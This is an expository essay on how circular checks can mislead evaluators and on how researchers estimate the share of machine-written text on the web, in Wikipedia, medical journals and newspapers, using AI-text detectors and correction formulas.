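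The argument about perception shows that an independent check need not be independent in every respect. Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick, but she would read both with the same eyes. Titelbaum complains that the literature says very little about what "independent" means. The dipstick is independent of the gauge in the statistical sense, because a stuck needle does not change the mark that gasoline leaves on the dipstick. The shared eyesight does little harm, but two language models that learned the same mistake from the same text share the cause of the error.

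### Thermometers that corrected the senses

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a study of how scientists learned to measure heat, describes a circle that did lead to better knowledge. People first used their senses to judge temperature instruments. A tube of fluid looked promising if the fluid expanded when things felt hotter. Later they used the instruments to correct their senses. If you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

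Scientists still had no independent standard for choosing among thermometers. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared instruments of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. But instruments that agree may share an error, as may two runs of the same model.

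James Joule and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a way to correct the gas thermometer as well. They forced gas through a porous plug and measured the change in its temperature with existing thermometers. An ideal gas would have shown no change. They could use the size of the change to calculate how far a real-gas thermometer departed from Thomson's absolute scale, even though the thermometers they used still needed correction.

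Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then revise the first in light of the second. In each round of bootstrapping, Roxanne adds only more readings from the same gauge, so a constant error would survive. The thermometer makers instead added facts about glass, mercury and gases that did not depend on anyone's beliefs about temperature, and they changed the current standard when those facts contradicted it.

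*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* objects to models judging model output. The objection is fair when the judge adds no new evidence and shares the mistakes of the model it judges, but it is too sweeping when the judge runs a program or takes a measurement, because the result may contradict both models.

A benchmark team that uses a model to find errors in a human answer key is bootstrapping, as Roxanne did, if it accepts the model's answer wherever the two disagree. If it looks up the disputed answers in an outside source, it is closer to the iteration of Chang's scientists, but it can still introduce a bias. Suppose a key for 1,000 yes/no items contains 100 errors and the model shares 40 of them. Looking up every disagreement removes the other 60. The key is now 96% accurate instead of 90%, but the model shares all the remaining errors. By the agreement formula, the model's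 score goes from two points below its true accuracy to four points above it. To find the remaining errors, the team must also look up some items on which the model and the key agree.

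## How the share of machine-written text is measured

Web pages, reviews and encyclopedia articles rarely record whether a language model wrote them. Researchers therefore have to infer origin from wording to estimate prevalence, the share of a source's texts that are machine-written. Some run an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a given text, on each document. Others compare word frequencies across a whole collection. Both methods make errors, so a prevalence estimate also requires an estimate of the method's error rate.

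### Detectors that judge one text at a time

Commercial classifiers such as Pangram and GPTZero are trained on examples of human and machine writing. Pangram labels a text "AI", "Human" or "Mixed" and scores the extent of AI assistance from 0 to 1. It divides long texts into passages and labels each one.

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, needs no labelled examples. It starts from perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word of a text. Models mostly produce likely words, so machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. But perplexity also depends on the subject. A recipe for pine-needle ice cream will contain unlikely words and so have high perplexity, even if a model wrote it.

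Binoculars allows for this by using a second model. At each point in the text, the second model gives a probability for every possible next word, and Binoculars calculates how badly the first model would predict a word drawn from those probabilities. The average over the text is the cross-perplexity, which is high when even a model's own wording would be hard to predict. Binoculars then divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity. A low ratio means the words are about as predictable as a model's would have been, so Binoculars flags the text as machine-written.

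A third option is to ask a general-purpose model who wrote the text. Researchers used to dismiss this method, and results from a year or two ago support their view. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same prompt and a sample of 860 documents. On whether a person or a model had written the prose, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55%, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 94%.

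The best detectors of 2026 do very well on standard tests. In a collection of texts from 24 public datasets, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The 2023 complaints that detectors are biased against non-native English writers concern older tools, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that a Pangram version from May 2026 wrongly flags such writing less often than before. Good detectors can still fail on unusual kinds of text. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of scientific writing, Pangram 4 caught only 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs when the text was extracted from a PDF.

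### From the share flagged to the share machine-written

Two error rates connect the share of texts that a detector flags with the prevalence. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Let q be the share of all texts flagged and p the prevalence. Machine-written texts make up a share p of the collection, and human-written texts make up the remaining 1 − p, so

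q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × FPR.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a detector flags 6% of a collection, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and a sensitivity of 60%. Then p, the true share of machine-written texts, is (6 − 1) / (60 − 1), or about 8.5%. The true share is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more machine-written texts than it wrongly flags human ones.

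The prevalence estimate depends heavily on the two error rates. If the FPR were 4.5%, the same 6% flag rate would imply a prevalence of 2.7%. If the FPR were 1% but the sensitivity 30%, it would imply 17%. When few texts are machine-written, a small error in the assumed FPR can greatly distort the estimate.

An estimate of prevalence can be accurate even when the detector misclassifies many individual texts. In a collection of 1,000 texts, 8.5% of them machine-written, the detector in the example would flag 51 of the 85 machine-written texts and nine of the 915 human-written ones, so about one flag in seven would be false. A benchmark builder who deleted all 60 flagged texts would still have 34 machine-written texts among the remaining 940, and they would be the ones the detector is worst at recognising.

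Detector verdicts on single texts also affect their authors. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The author denies using AI.

### Estimates from word frequencies

In *Monitoring AI-modified content at scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) estimate the share of machine-written text in a whole collection without classifying single texts. They treat the collection as a mixture in which a share p of the text follows a model's word frequencies and the rest follows those of human writers. They take the human frequencies from texts written before ChatGPT and the model frequencies from texts they have a model generate. They then find the value of p that best fits the collection.

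When only one word is counted, this method reduces to the correction formula. Suppose "intricate" appears in 2% of human abstracts and 12% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 4% of the abstracts in a new collection, p is (4 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 20%. The word acts as a detector with a sensitivity of 12% and an FPR of 2%. Such a detector would be useless for judging one abstract, but counting many such words across thousands of abstracts can give a precise estimate of p.

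Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications*, estimate the share without machine-written examples. They look for words whose use rose sharply after 2022, project each word's earlier trend forward and measure the excess. If the trend predicts that a word will appear in 2% of abstracts and it appears in 4%, then models were probably used in at least 2% of all abstracts. The true share could be much higher, since many machine-written abstracts will not contain the word. In the formula, the sensitivity is unknown but cannot exceed 100%, so p is at least q − FPR.

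Russo and colleagues (2025) used similar reasoning for peer reviews, subtracting an estimated false positive rate from the share that GPTZero flagged. People may pick up the new vocabulary themselves, and a method based on word counts would then treat their writing as machine-written.

### Text from before 2022 as a control

To measure a detector's false positive rate, researchers need texts they know people wrote. Almost no web text came from a capable language model before 2022, so nearly every flag on an older page must be a mistake. Older web pages are also more like the pages researchers want to measure than student essays or other benchmark texts are.

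A detector can wrongly flag a much larger share of web pages than of benchmark texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a free version of the detector Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them more than the writing did.

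The flagged pages could in principle have been early machine-written text. To check, the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged. This is good evidence that the free version's flags were errors, although both detectors come from the same company.

Old text becomes a worse control every year. Pages have grown longer since 2019, site templates change, and people who read a lot of machine-written text may start to write like it. Any of these could change the false positive rate, but researchers cannot remeasure it on new pages because they don't know which ones people wrote. Old material can also have new text added to it, and Desai and colleagues excluded some web snippets from before 2022 because they had machine-written summaries attached.

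A general-purpose model may also recognise a control text by its date rather than its style. For texts with human ideas and human prose, 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations used a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. This probably had little effect on the model's error rate. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the strongest models changed at most four verdicts on the prose, no more than when the researchers repeated the original prompt.

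### The web-wide estimate

Visokay and colleagues used these methods to estimate how much of the public web is machine-written. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted a page as machine-written if it had at least 500 characters of main text and a model had written or edited that text. The study therefore leaves out short posts, apps, pages behind logins and sites that block web crawlers.

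A simple random sample would contain few pages from the most important sites. The researchers therefore sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. They included every site in the top tier, about 900 per snapshot, and sampled from the others. In the final calculation they weighted each kind of page by its share of the archive.

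The free version of Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the pages containing English. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from a plausible range for each unknown quantity and narrows it using the data. In effect, the model applies the correction formula to many kinds of page at once while estimating the detectors' error rates. Most of the information about false positive rates comes from old pages, and the starting range for sensitivity comes from benchmarks of machine-written text. Like Hui and Walter's method for medical tests, the model assumes that the two detectors' errors are conditionally independent.

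An estimated 23.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% range of 22.9–24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 23.6% |
| Most central tier of sites | 11.6% |
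| Least central tier of sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Sites ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Sites ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Sites ending in .gov | 5.8% |

The two least central tiers, mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase. Evaluators are more likely to take reference texts from well-connected sites, where the share of machine-written text is lower. The top tier includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, but these sites are so different that their average is weak evidence about any one of them.

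The 95% range understates the uncertainty. The model assumes that each detector's error rates changed at most once after 2021. Variants that kept this assumption and let prevalence change over time gave estimates of 22.3–24.2%. When the researchers ruled out any change in the error rates, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, they let the FPR change gradually, and the estimates for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. The trial's data could not show which version was right. Without new pages known to be written by people, a rise in flags could come from either more machine-written text or more false flags.

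The estimate also depends mostly on one detector. The two detectors made independent errors on old English pages, where they both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But Binoculars contributed little to detecting newer machine-written text. It flagged 73% of the machine-written texts in RAID, a 2024 benchmark with outputs largely from 2023 models, but only 8–13% of the web pages that Pangram flagged in the most recent snapshots. According to the fitted model, its sensitivity before 2022 would barely have differed from its false positive rate, which makes the denominator of the correction formula close to zero.

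The estimates for other languages are even less reliable. The free version of Pangram caught 36% of the non-English machine-written texts in a benchmark, while Pangram 4 caught 71% of them. Those texts came from 2023 models, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages for which the researchers had no test texts. The estimated machine-written share of non-English pages ranged from 13% to 22%, depending on the version of the Bayesian model. The share was higher for English pages in every version, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

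### New pages and all pages

Headlines about the web often give much higher or lower figures than 24%, partly because they count different things. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), whom Visokay and colleagues cite, found that about 35% of new English pages in the Internet Archive were machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025. The company Graphite (2026) put the share among newly published English articles at nearly half. Both figures cover new material, while the 24% covers everything on the web at one time, including pages from before 2022.

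Suppose a site has 1,000 human-written pages and adds 200 a year, half of them machine-written. After one year, 100 of its 1,200 pages (8%) are machine-written, and after three years, 300 of 1,600 (19%) are. The share among new pages stays at 50% while the share among all pages rises. Graphite's finding that the share of new articles levelled off after early 2025 is therefore compatible with the faster growth Visokay and colleagues found for the web as a whole.

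An evaluator who writes test questions from this month's articles should look at the share of machine-written text among new pages. The share among all pages is more relevant to someone who checks a model's claims by searching the web.

Even studies of all pages can disagree. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that a detector flagged 10% of English pages randomly sampled from Common Crawl, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages. Pew did not correct for detector errors. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged only 13–19% of English pages if they had included very short pages and scored raw pages without extracting the main text. These choices explain much of the gap, though even 13% is above Pew's figure.

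### Testing detectors against texts of unknown origin

Estimating a detector's sensitivity requires texts that are known to be machine-written. Published texts seldom say whether a model wrote them, so researchers usually generate test texts themselves, and the estimate depends on the texts they generate. Across the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, the sensitivity of the free version of Pangram on English text ranged from 66% to 100%. Machine-written text on the web may differ from all of these benchmarks, because it comes from newer models and other prompts, and people edit it afterwards.

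A test is even less informative when its texts resemble the detector's training examples. One benchmark came from the dataset used to train the free version of Pangram. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity on fully machine-written English text from 73% to 90%. The correction formula would then have lowered the prevalence estimate by about a fifth. Visokay and colleagues excluded that benchmark for Pangram but kept it for Binoculars, which had not been trained on it.

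The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used are public, so the newest models might have seen them in training. To check, the researchers collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the study. Nobody knew for certain who had written these articles, so the researchers used Pangram 4.1's verdicts as the reference. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93–98% of the articles.

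This is the same problem as with a model-written answer key. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 articles are machine-written, and Pangram and another detector agree on every article but both miss the same 50. Each then has a sensitivity of only 80%. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human, and Desai and colleagues note that these may not be false positives, since nobody can verify who wrote the articles. For the same reason, some articles that both detectors labelled human may also be machine-written. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, which may explain the choice of reference but does not make it wrong.

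Detectors miss some of the same machine-written texts. When Visokay and colleagues tested two versions of Pangram on RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the free version had missed but only 4% of those it had caught. Even the free Pangram and Binoculars, which work in different ways and share no training data, tended to miss the same texts (correlation 0.27). Agreement on the news articles makes it less likely that the models' high scores came from memorising benchmarks, but it does not show how much machine-written news both detectors miss.

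Desai and colleagues also tested the detectors on 200 stories published by people or generated by models after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. This is stronger evidence than agreement with Pangram, because the researchers did not rely on another detector to determine whether a person or a model wrote each story.

Researchers can also label text without relying on a detector by recording how people write it. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor that logged every change and every request to a model. They discarded texts into which the writer had pasted more than 60 characters at once from elsewhere. The logs for the remaining 362 texts show which words came from a model. Visokay and colleagues tried their two detectors on the 258 texts that people and models had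 written together. The free version of Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. The collection is small and consists of essays and scientific writing, so these figures may not hold for text on the web.

### What counts as machine-written

The versions of Pangram that Visokay and colleagues tested flagged a quarter or more of the logged texts in which a model had supplied less than a quarter of the words. Whether those flags are errors depends on how much help from a model makes a text "machine-written".

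Dycke and colleagues counted a text as machine-written if a model had supplied at least half of its words. By that definition, GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of human texts and Pangram 15.5%. Desai and colleagues measured a false positive rate near zero, but their human texts were written without any help from a model, whereas those in the first study could be almost half machine-written. Two existing test collections that Dycke and colleagues examined label every document as machine-written, including some in which none of the final words came from a model.

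Light editing is the hardest case. Many of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used count human text as machine-written once it has passed through a model. In the lightest edits in one dataset, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these texts. The leading models identified 77–81% of these texts.

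Prevalence studies also use different thresholds for counting text as AI-generated. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) counts both "AI" and "Mixed" labels as detected AI and says it measures only what current tools can detect. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* classes a book as having "light" AI text if Pangram flags up to a quarter of its passages, and "substantial" AI text if Pangram flags more. A book with one flagged passage could therefore raise the share of books with any AI text without raising the share with substantial AI text.

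When an evaluator uses a text as a reference, the origin of its claims matters more than the origin of its wording. A volunteer who rewrites a model's answer in his own words passes on the model's mistakes, but a detector that examines only the prose would tend to class his text as human. It would tend to flag an article that a historian wrote and had a model polish, even though the mistakes in it are her own. Desai and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting with stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram 4.1 correctly classed 96% of them as human prose.

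The researchers also asked general-purpose models where the ideas had come from. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the model's ideas in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Even a detector that is good at recognising ideas would probably miss a wrong birth year that a person has copied from a model, because it has almost none of the clues to its origin that a story's plot and structure provide.

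## Measured shares in Wikipedia, journals and news

Evaluators often check a model's claims against Wikipedia, so machine-written text there matters more to them than on most websites. Wikipedia also keeps a public record of every edit, which lets researchers see who added a passage and when. Most measurements so far cover new articles in the English edition.

### The first estimate

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, collected 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 and, for comparison, 2,965 from before March 2022, when few people had access to a model that could write an article. They adjusted the detectors GPTZero and Binoculars to each flag about 1% of the older articles, then ran them on both sets.

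| Flagged by | New articles (2,909) | Old articles (2,965) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 156 | 39 |
| Binoculars | 96 | 31 |
| Both | 45 | 0 |

GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Brooks and colleagues subtracted 1% for false flags and reported 4.36% as a lower bound, because they could not tell how many machine-written articles the detector had missed. Based on the counts in the table, GPTZero flagged 1.3% of the old articles, and subtracting that instead gives a slightly lower bound of 4.0%.

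The overlap between the detectors is good evidence that many of the flags are right. Both detectors flagged the same 45 new articles, compared with about five expected if their flags were independent. There were no old articles that both flagged.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of machine-written articles. With a 1% false positive rate, about 68 of Binoculars' 96 flags would be correct. GPTZero flagged 45 of those 68, or about two thirds. If it caught two thirds of all the machine-written articles, its roughly 128 correct flags would put the total at about 190, or 6.5% of the new articles. The true share would be higher if the two detectors tend to miss the same articles, as Visokay and colleagues found for Binoculars and Pangram.

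Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight promoted a business, website or other organisation. One described a British country estate and its notable former residents, but a moderator noticed that the house was for sale and that one of the reference links was labelled "fictional". Another eight pushed a political view. In other cases, the writers seemed to know their subject, such as fungi or snake breeds, and to be using a model to write it up.

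Bayer reviewed the paper in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, written for the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. His first complaint is that the paper does not report how many of the machine-written articles survived. Most of the 45 already carried a warning, and moderators had deleted some of them. The study therefore does not show whether the text people read on Wikipedia had become more likely to be machine-written.

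Bayer considers the reliability of the detectors a more important problem. Binoculars had done almost perfectly on an earlier set of Wikipedia-style articles, but researchers had produced those by giving a model a title and a minimum length, and real editors use models in more varied ways. The old and new Wikipedia articles also differed in ways that could have produced extra false flags in the new ones. Volunteers had been revising the old articles for years, and the researchers extracted the text of the two sets with different software, which can affect a detector. These differences are less likely to explain the 45 shared flags, since both detectors would have had to wrongly flag the same articles.

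### Later figures

By late 2025 the measured share was much higher. Ellia Lebleu is a founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for machine-written text and removes it when it breaks Wikipedia's guidelines. She worked with the company behind Pangram to measure how much of this text Wikipedia was receiving. She told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that Pangram had flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 or 16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. She called these figures a "very conservative lower bound", since Pangram had flagged nothing in Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT.

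The rise from 4% to 20% overstates the change in what readers see. Lebleu's figures include drafts, many of which never become articles. She says that most machine-written submissions come from new editors, whose work often starts as a draft. The two studies also used different detectors, so some of the increase may come from Pangram missing less machine-written text.

Lebleu offers two explanations for the fall in early 2026. New rules may have discouraged people from using models, or the models may have improved faster than the detectors. Wikipedia's strict rule dates only from 20 March 2026, so it had little time to affect those early months, although a weaker rule had existed since November 2025.

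Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its January 2026 report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, gives more detailed data. Staff ran Pangram on all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022, and it flagged 178 of them (5.8%). None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the flagged share rose every term afterward.

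In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began scanning participants' edits almost as soon as they made them and emailing anyone whose text Pangram flagged. According to Wiki Education's later update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the share of student work that Pangram flagged peaked in the spring term of 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. The earlier figure of 5.8% is lower because it is an average that includes articles from before ChatGPT.

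Most of that text never reached Wikipedia's readers. Of 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, 314 were for live articles and the rest were for practice exercises and drafts. About 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the 25% staff had expected from the earlier trend.

The emails probably helped, but the 25% figure is a projection, and there was no comparison group of unwarned participants. People who know about a detector can also try to evade it. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and that tools for disguising such text are improving.

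### Real sources that do not support the claim

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 flagged articles against their sources. Only 7% of the articles had invented references, fewer than the staff had expected. More than two thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning they had plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but those sources did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation failed.

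A claim that fails verification may still be true. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel discussion with Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer. Ross explained that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when they have to link a particular claim to a particular source. The two-thirds figure therefore measures unsupported text, and the share of false claims could be much smaller.

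It is also unclear how much worse the flagged articles were than others, because Wiki Education does not report a similar check of articles that Pangram classed as human. People also attach the wrong footnotes to sentences, though it would be surprising if nearly every citation in an ordinary student article failed. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who assigns Wikipedia articles to his students, said on the panel that he had found a verification failure in every text that Pangram flagged. But he knew which texts were under suspicion, and a single failure is easy to find in a long article.

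WikiProject AI Cleanup gives an example of such a failure. Someone had added machine-written passages to the article on the beetle species *Estola albosignata*. The cited German and French sources existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the case.

Invented references used to be a useful warning sign because an editor could find out that a book did not exist without having to read any sources. Lebleu says that they are now much rarer because models can search for real sources, but that citations that do not support the text are "extremely commonplace". An editor has to read each cited source to find these.

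Evaluators who build a test only from Wikipedia sentences with footnotes can't assume that an outside source supports each one. In the articles that Wiki Education checked, the information often came from somewhere other than the cited source, most likely from the model's training data. A related model may have learned the same information, including any mistakes.

### Wikipedia's rules

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on AI-generated content in stages. Under a guideline from 24 November 2025, editors should not use language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not cover additions to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

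On 20 March 2026 volunteers adopted the current rule, which prohibits the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the rule's stated reason, that text from language models often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Futurism's *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content* reports the vote as 40 to 2, while other outlets report 44 to 2.

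Lebleu, who proposed the rule, also worried about programs that edit on their own. Adair reports that in early March a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and changed other pages. Such a program can work around the clock and add more text than volunteers have time to check.

*AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban's two exceptions as small. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language edition, if they know both languages well enough to check the result. Each edition sets its own policy, and Spanish Wikipedia's ban has neither exception, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles,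 allows limited editing use* (2026).

English Wikipedia's "speedy deletion" rules let an administrator remove a page at once, without the usual waiting period or discussion. Since 2025 these rules have covered pages with clear signs that a model wrote them and nobody reviewed the result, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that do not exist. 林 reports that a high score from an AI-text detector is not sufficient grounds for speedy deletion, because detectors make mistakes and people can write in a similar style. The new rule against machine-written text is therefore easiest to enforce against careless users.

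Wiki Education instead checks flagged text against its sources. Staff remove the text from live articles and ask the participant to quote, for each claim, the source passage that supports it. Participants may restore the text only if they can do this.

For someone who uses Wikipedia as a reference, checking the sources is a better safeguard than a rule about who wrote the words. An editor could read a wrong date in a chatbot's answer and put it into a sentence of his own without breaking such a rule. Asking for the supporting passage would expose the mistake, unless the source contained it too. But Wiki Education's staff say that verifying a machine-written article takes them far longer than researching and writing one themselves. Another volunteer has built a program that checks whether a source supports a claim. The program is itself an AI model, and Lebleu warns that it will sometimes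 be wrong.

### Translation and small editions

Machine translation was common on Wikipedia before chatbots existed. Wikipedia added Google Translate to its translation tool in January 2019. A study cited by Bayer found that editors then produced 149% more content through translation across more than a hundred languages.

Translated articles complicate the prevalence figures, because detectors can flag them as machine-written. Brooks and colleagues found an Italian contributor who had created 57 articles that Binoculars flagged and GPTZero did not. The contributor's notes showed that all 57 were translated from French Wikipedia. Software probably chose many of the words, but the claims came from the French articles. If people wrote the French articles, an evaluator only needs to worry about translation mistakes. If a model wrote them, its errors have spread to a second language, and someone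 who compares the two editions might take their agreement for confirmation.

Some Wikipedia editions consist largely of an older kind of automatic text. Brooks and colleagues mention the Swedish and Cebuano editions (Cebuano is a language of the Philippines), which contain millions of automatically generated pages. A program produced much of this text by filling sentence templates with entries from databases of species and places. It can copy a database's errors into many pages, but there is no particular reason for those errors to match a language model's.

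Small Wikipedia editions are more exposed to bad machine translations because they have few editors to correct them. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These are informed guesses, and nobody had measured the share with a detector. That would be difficult because detectors are least reliable in languages for which their makers have few examples.

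The consequences could also be greater for small languages than for English. Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of online text in many small languages, so developers train translation systems on it. A word mistranslated by one system can enter Wikipedia, then the next system's training data, and then a test that uses Wikipedia's sentences as examples of correct usage.

### Medical journals

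Medical papers are another common source of reference answers, and models have helped write a growing share of them. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. They counted an article if the detector estimated a probability above 50% that more than a tenth of it was machine-written. The share of articles counted rose from zero in the first month to just over 11% in the last.

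The study had about 186 articles in an average month, so the last figure probably represents around 20 articles and could easily be off by several points. In the months before chatbots became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles, and most of those flags were probably false. But the rise over the whole period is too large for either the small sample or false flags to explain.

Only 15 of the 7,251 articles disclosed that a model had helped with the writing, although the journal requires disclosure. The detector flagged six of those 15, which make up 3% of the 195 articles it flagged in total. It may have missed the other nine, or a model may have written less than a tenth of their text.

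The share was 6.7% for invited commentaries, 2.2% for original investigations and 1.4% for research letters. This is fairly reassuring for anyone who takes reference answers from the medical literature, since commentaries contain more opinion and fewer new measurements. Using a model to polish the discussion section of a clinical trial report does not change how many patients recovered, but the model could misstate the result or add a claim about earlier research that no cited study supports.

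The word-frequency method gives a similar result for medicine as a whole. Kobak and colleagues used it to estimate that models had helped to write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Authors may be especially willing to leave these short summaries to a model, so the share may not hold for full papers.

### Newspapers and press releases

Benchmark builders often take questions from recent news to avoid contamination. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,000 articles published on the websites of about 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram classed about 9% of them as partly or fully machine-written.

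Machine-written text was more common in small local papers than in large national ones. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were more than six times as likely as news articles to contain it. Of 100 flagged articles the researchers read from various newspapers, only five disclosed the use of AI. A test builder who wants to avoid machine-written news therefore cannot rely on disclosures, but choosing news reports from large papers would probably help.

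The organisations that journalists quote also use models. Brooks and colleagues collected 8,326 press releases from United Nations teams in 60 countries. GPTZero scored as many as 20% of the 2024 releases at 0.5 or higher, compared with 12.5% in 2023, 1.6% in 2022 and less than 1% in every earlier year. Translation into English may account for part of the rise.

### New text and all text

Almost all of these figures are for new text. As with web pages, the share of all text is usually much lower. In *JAMA Network Open*, the share was over 11% in the final month but 2.7% across the whole period since January 2022.

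The difference is likely to be larger for Wikipedia. The English edition had around seven million articles in December 2025 (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). If it had gained 200,000 articles a year for three years, models had written 10% of them and nobody had deleted any, it would contain 60,000 machine-written articles, less than 1% of its total.

This calculation leaves out machine-written passages in older articles, which could matter more. Wiki Education's staff know such passages exist because Pangram sometimes flagged drafts in which students had only copied a section from an existing article to work on. These cases don't show how common the passages are.

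An evaluator's exposure to machine-written text also depends on which articles a test uses. A biography test about famous people draws mostly on old entries that many volunteers watch. Test builders who worry about contamination tend to look for recent or obscure subjects instead, and articles on those subjects are the most likely to be machine-written and the least likely to have been checked.

Even a small share of generated text is too much for some purposes. wordfreq is a dataset of how often people use each word in dozens of languages. Robyn Speer compiled it from Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, social media and other web pages. In 2024 she announced that she would stop updating it and that its data would end in 2021, partly because Twitter and Reddit had closed off or begun charging for their data, and partly because generated text had spread through the web. Speer had always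 had to deal with spam, but she could usually recognise it. Fluent machine-written text is harder to remove, and it changes the word counts.

Researchers who estimate the prevalence of AI-generated text from word frequencies have the same difficulty. To update their record of human vocabulary, they would need newer texts and some other proof that people wrote them.

### Circular citation

Wikipedia relies on outside sources to keep its articles accurate, but sometimes an outside source has copied Wikipedia. Suppose a volunteer adds a wrong birth year to a biography without a citation, and a news website repeats it in a short profile based on the biography. Later another editor notices that the year has no source, finds the profile and cites it. A reader who checks the citation will find the same wrong year in the profile.

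This is circular citation, which Wikipedia's editors call "citogenesis". It happened before language models, when hurried journalists copied from Wikipedia. The footnote looks like a second source but adds no evidence, just as another reading from Roxanne's gauge would add none. It also passes Wiki Education's check, because the cited source does contain the claim.

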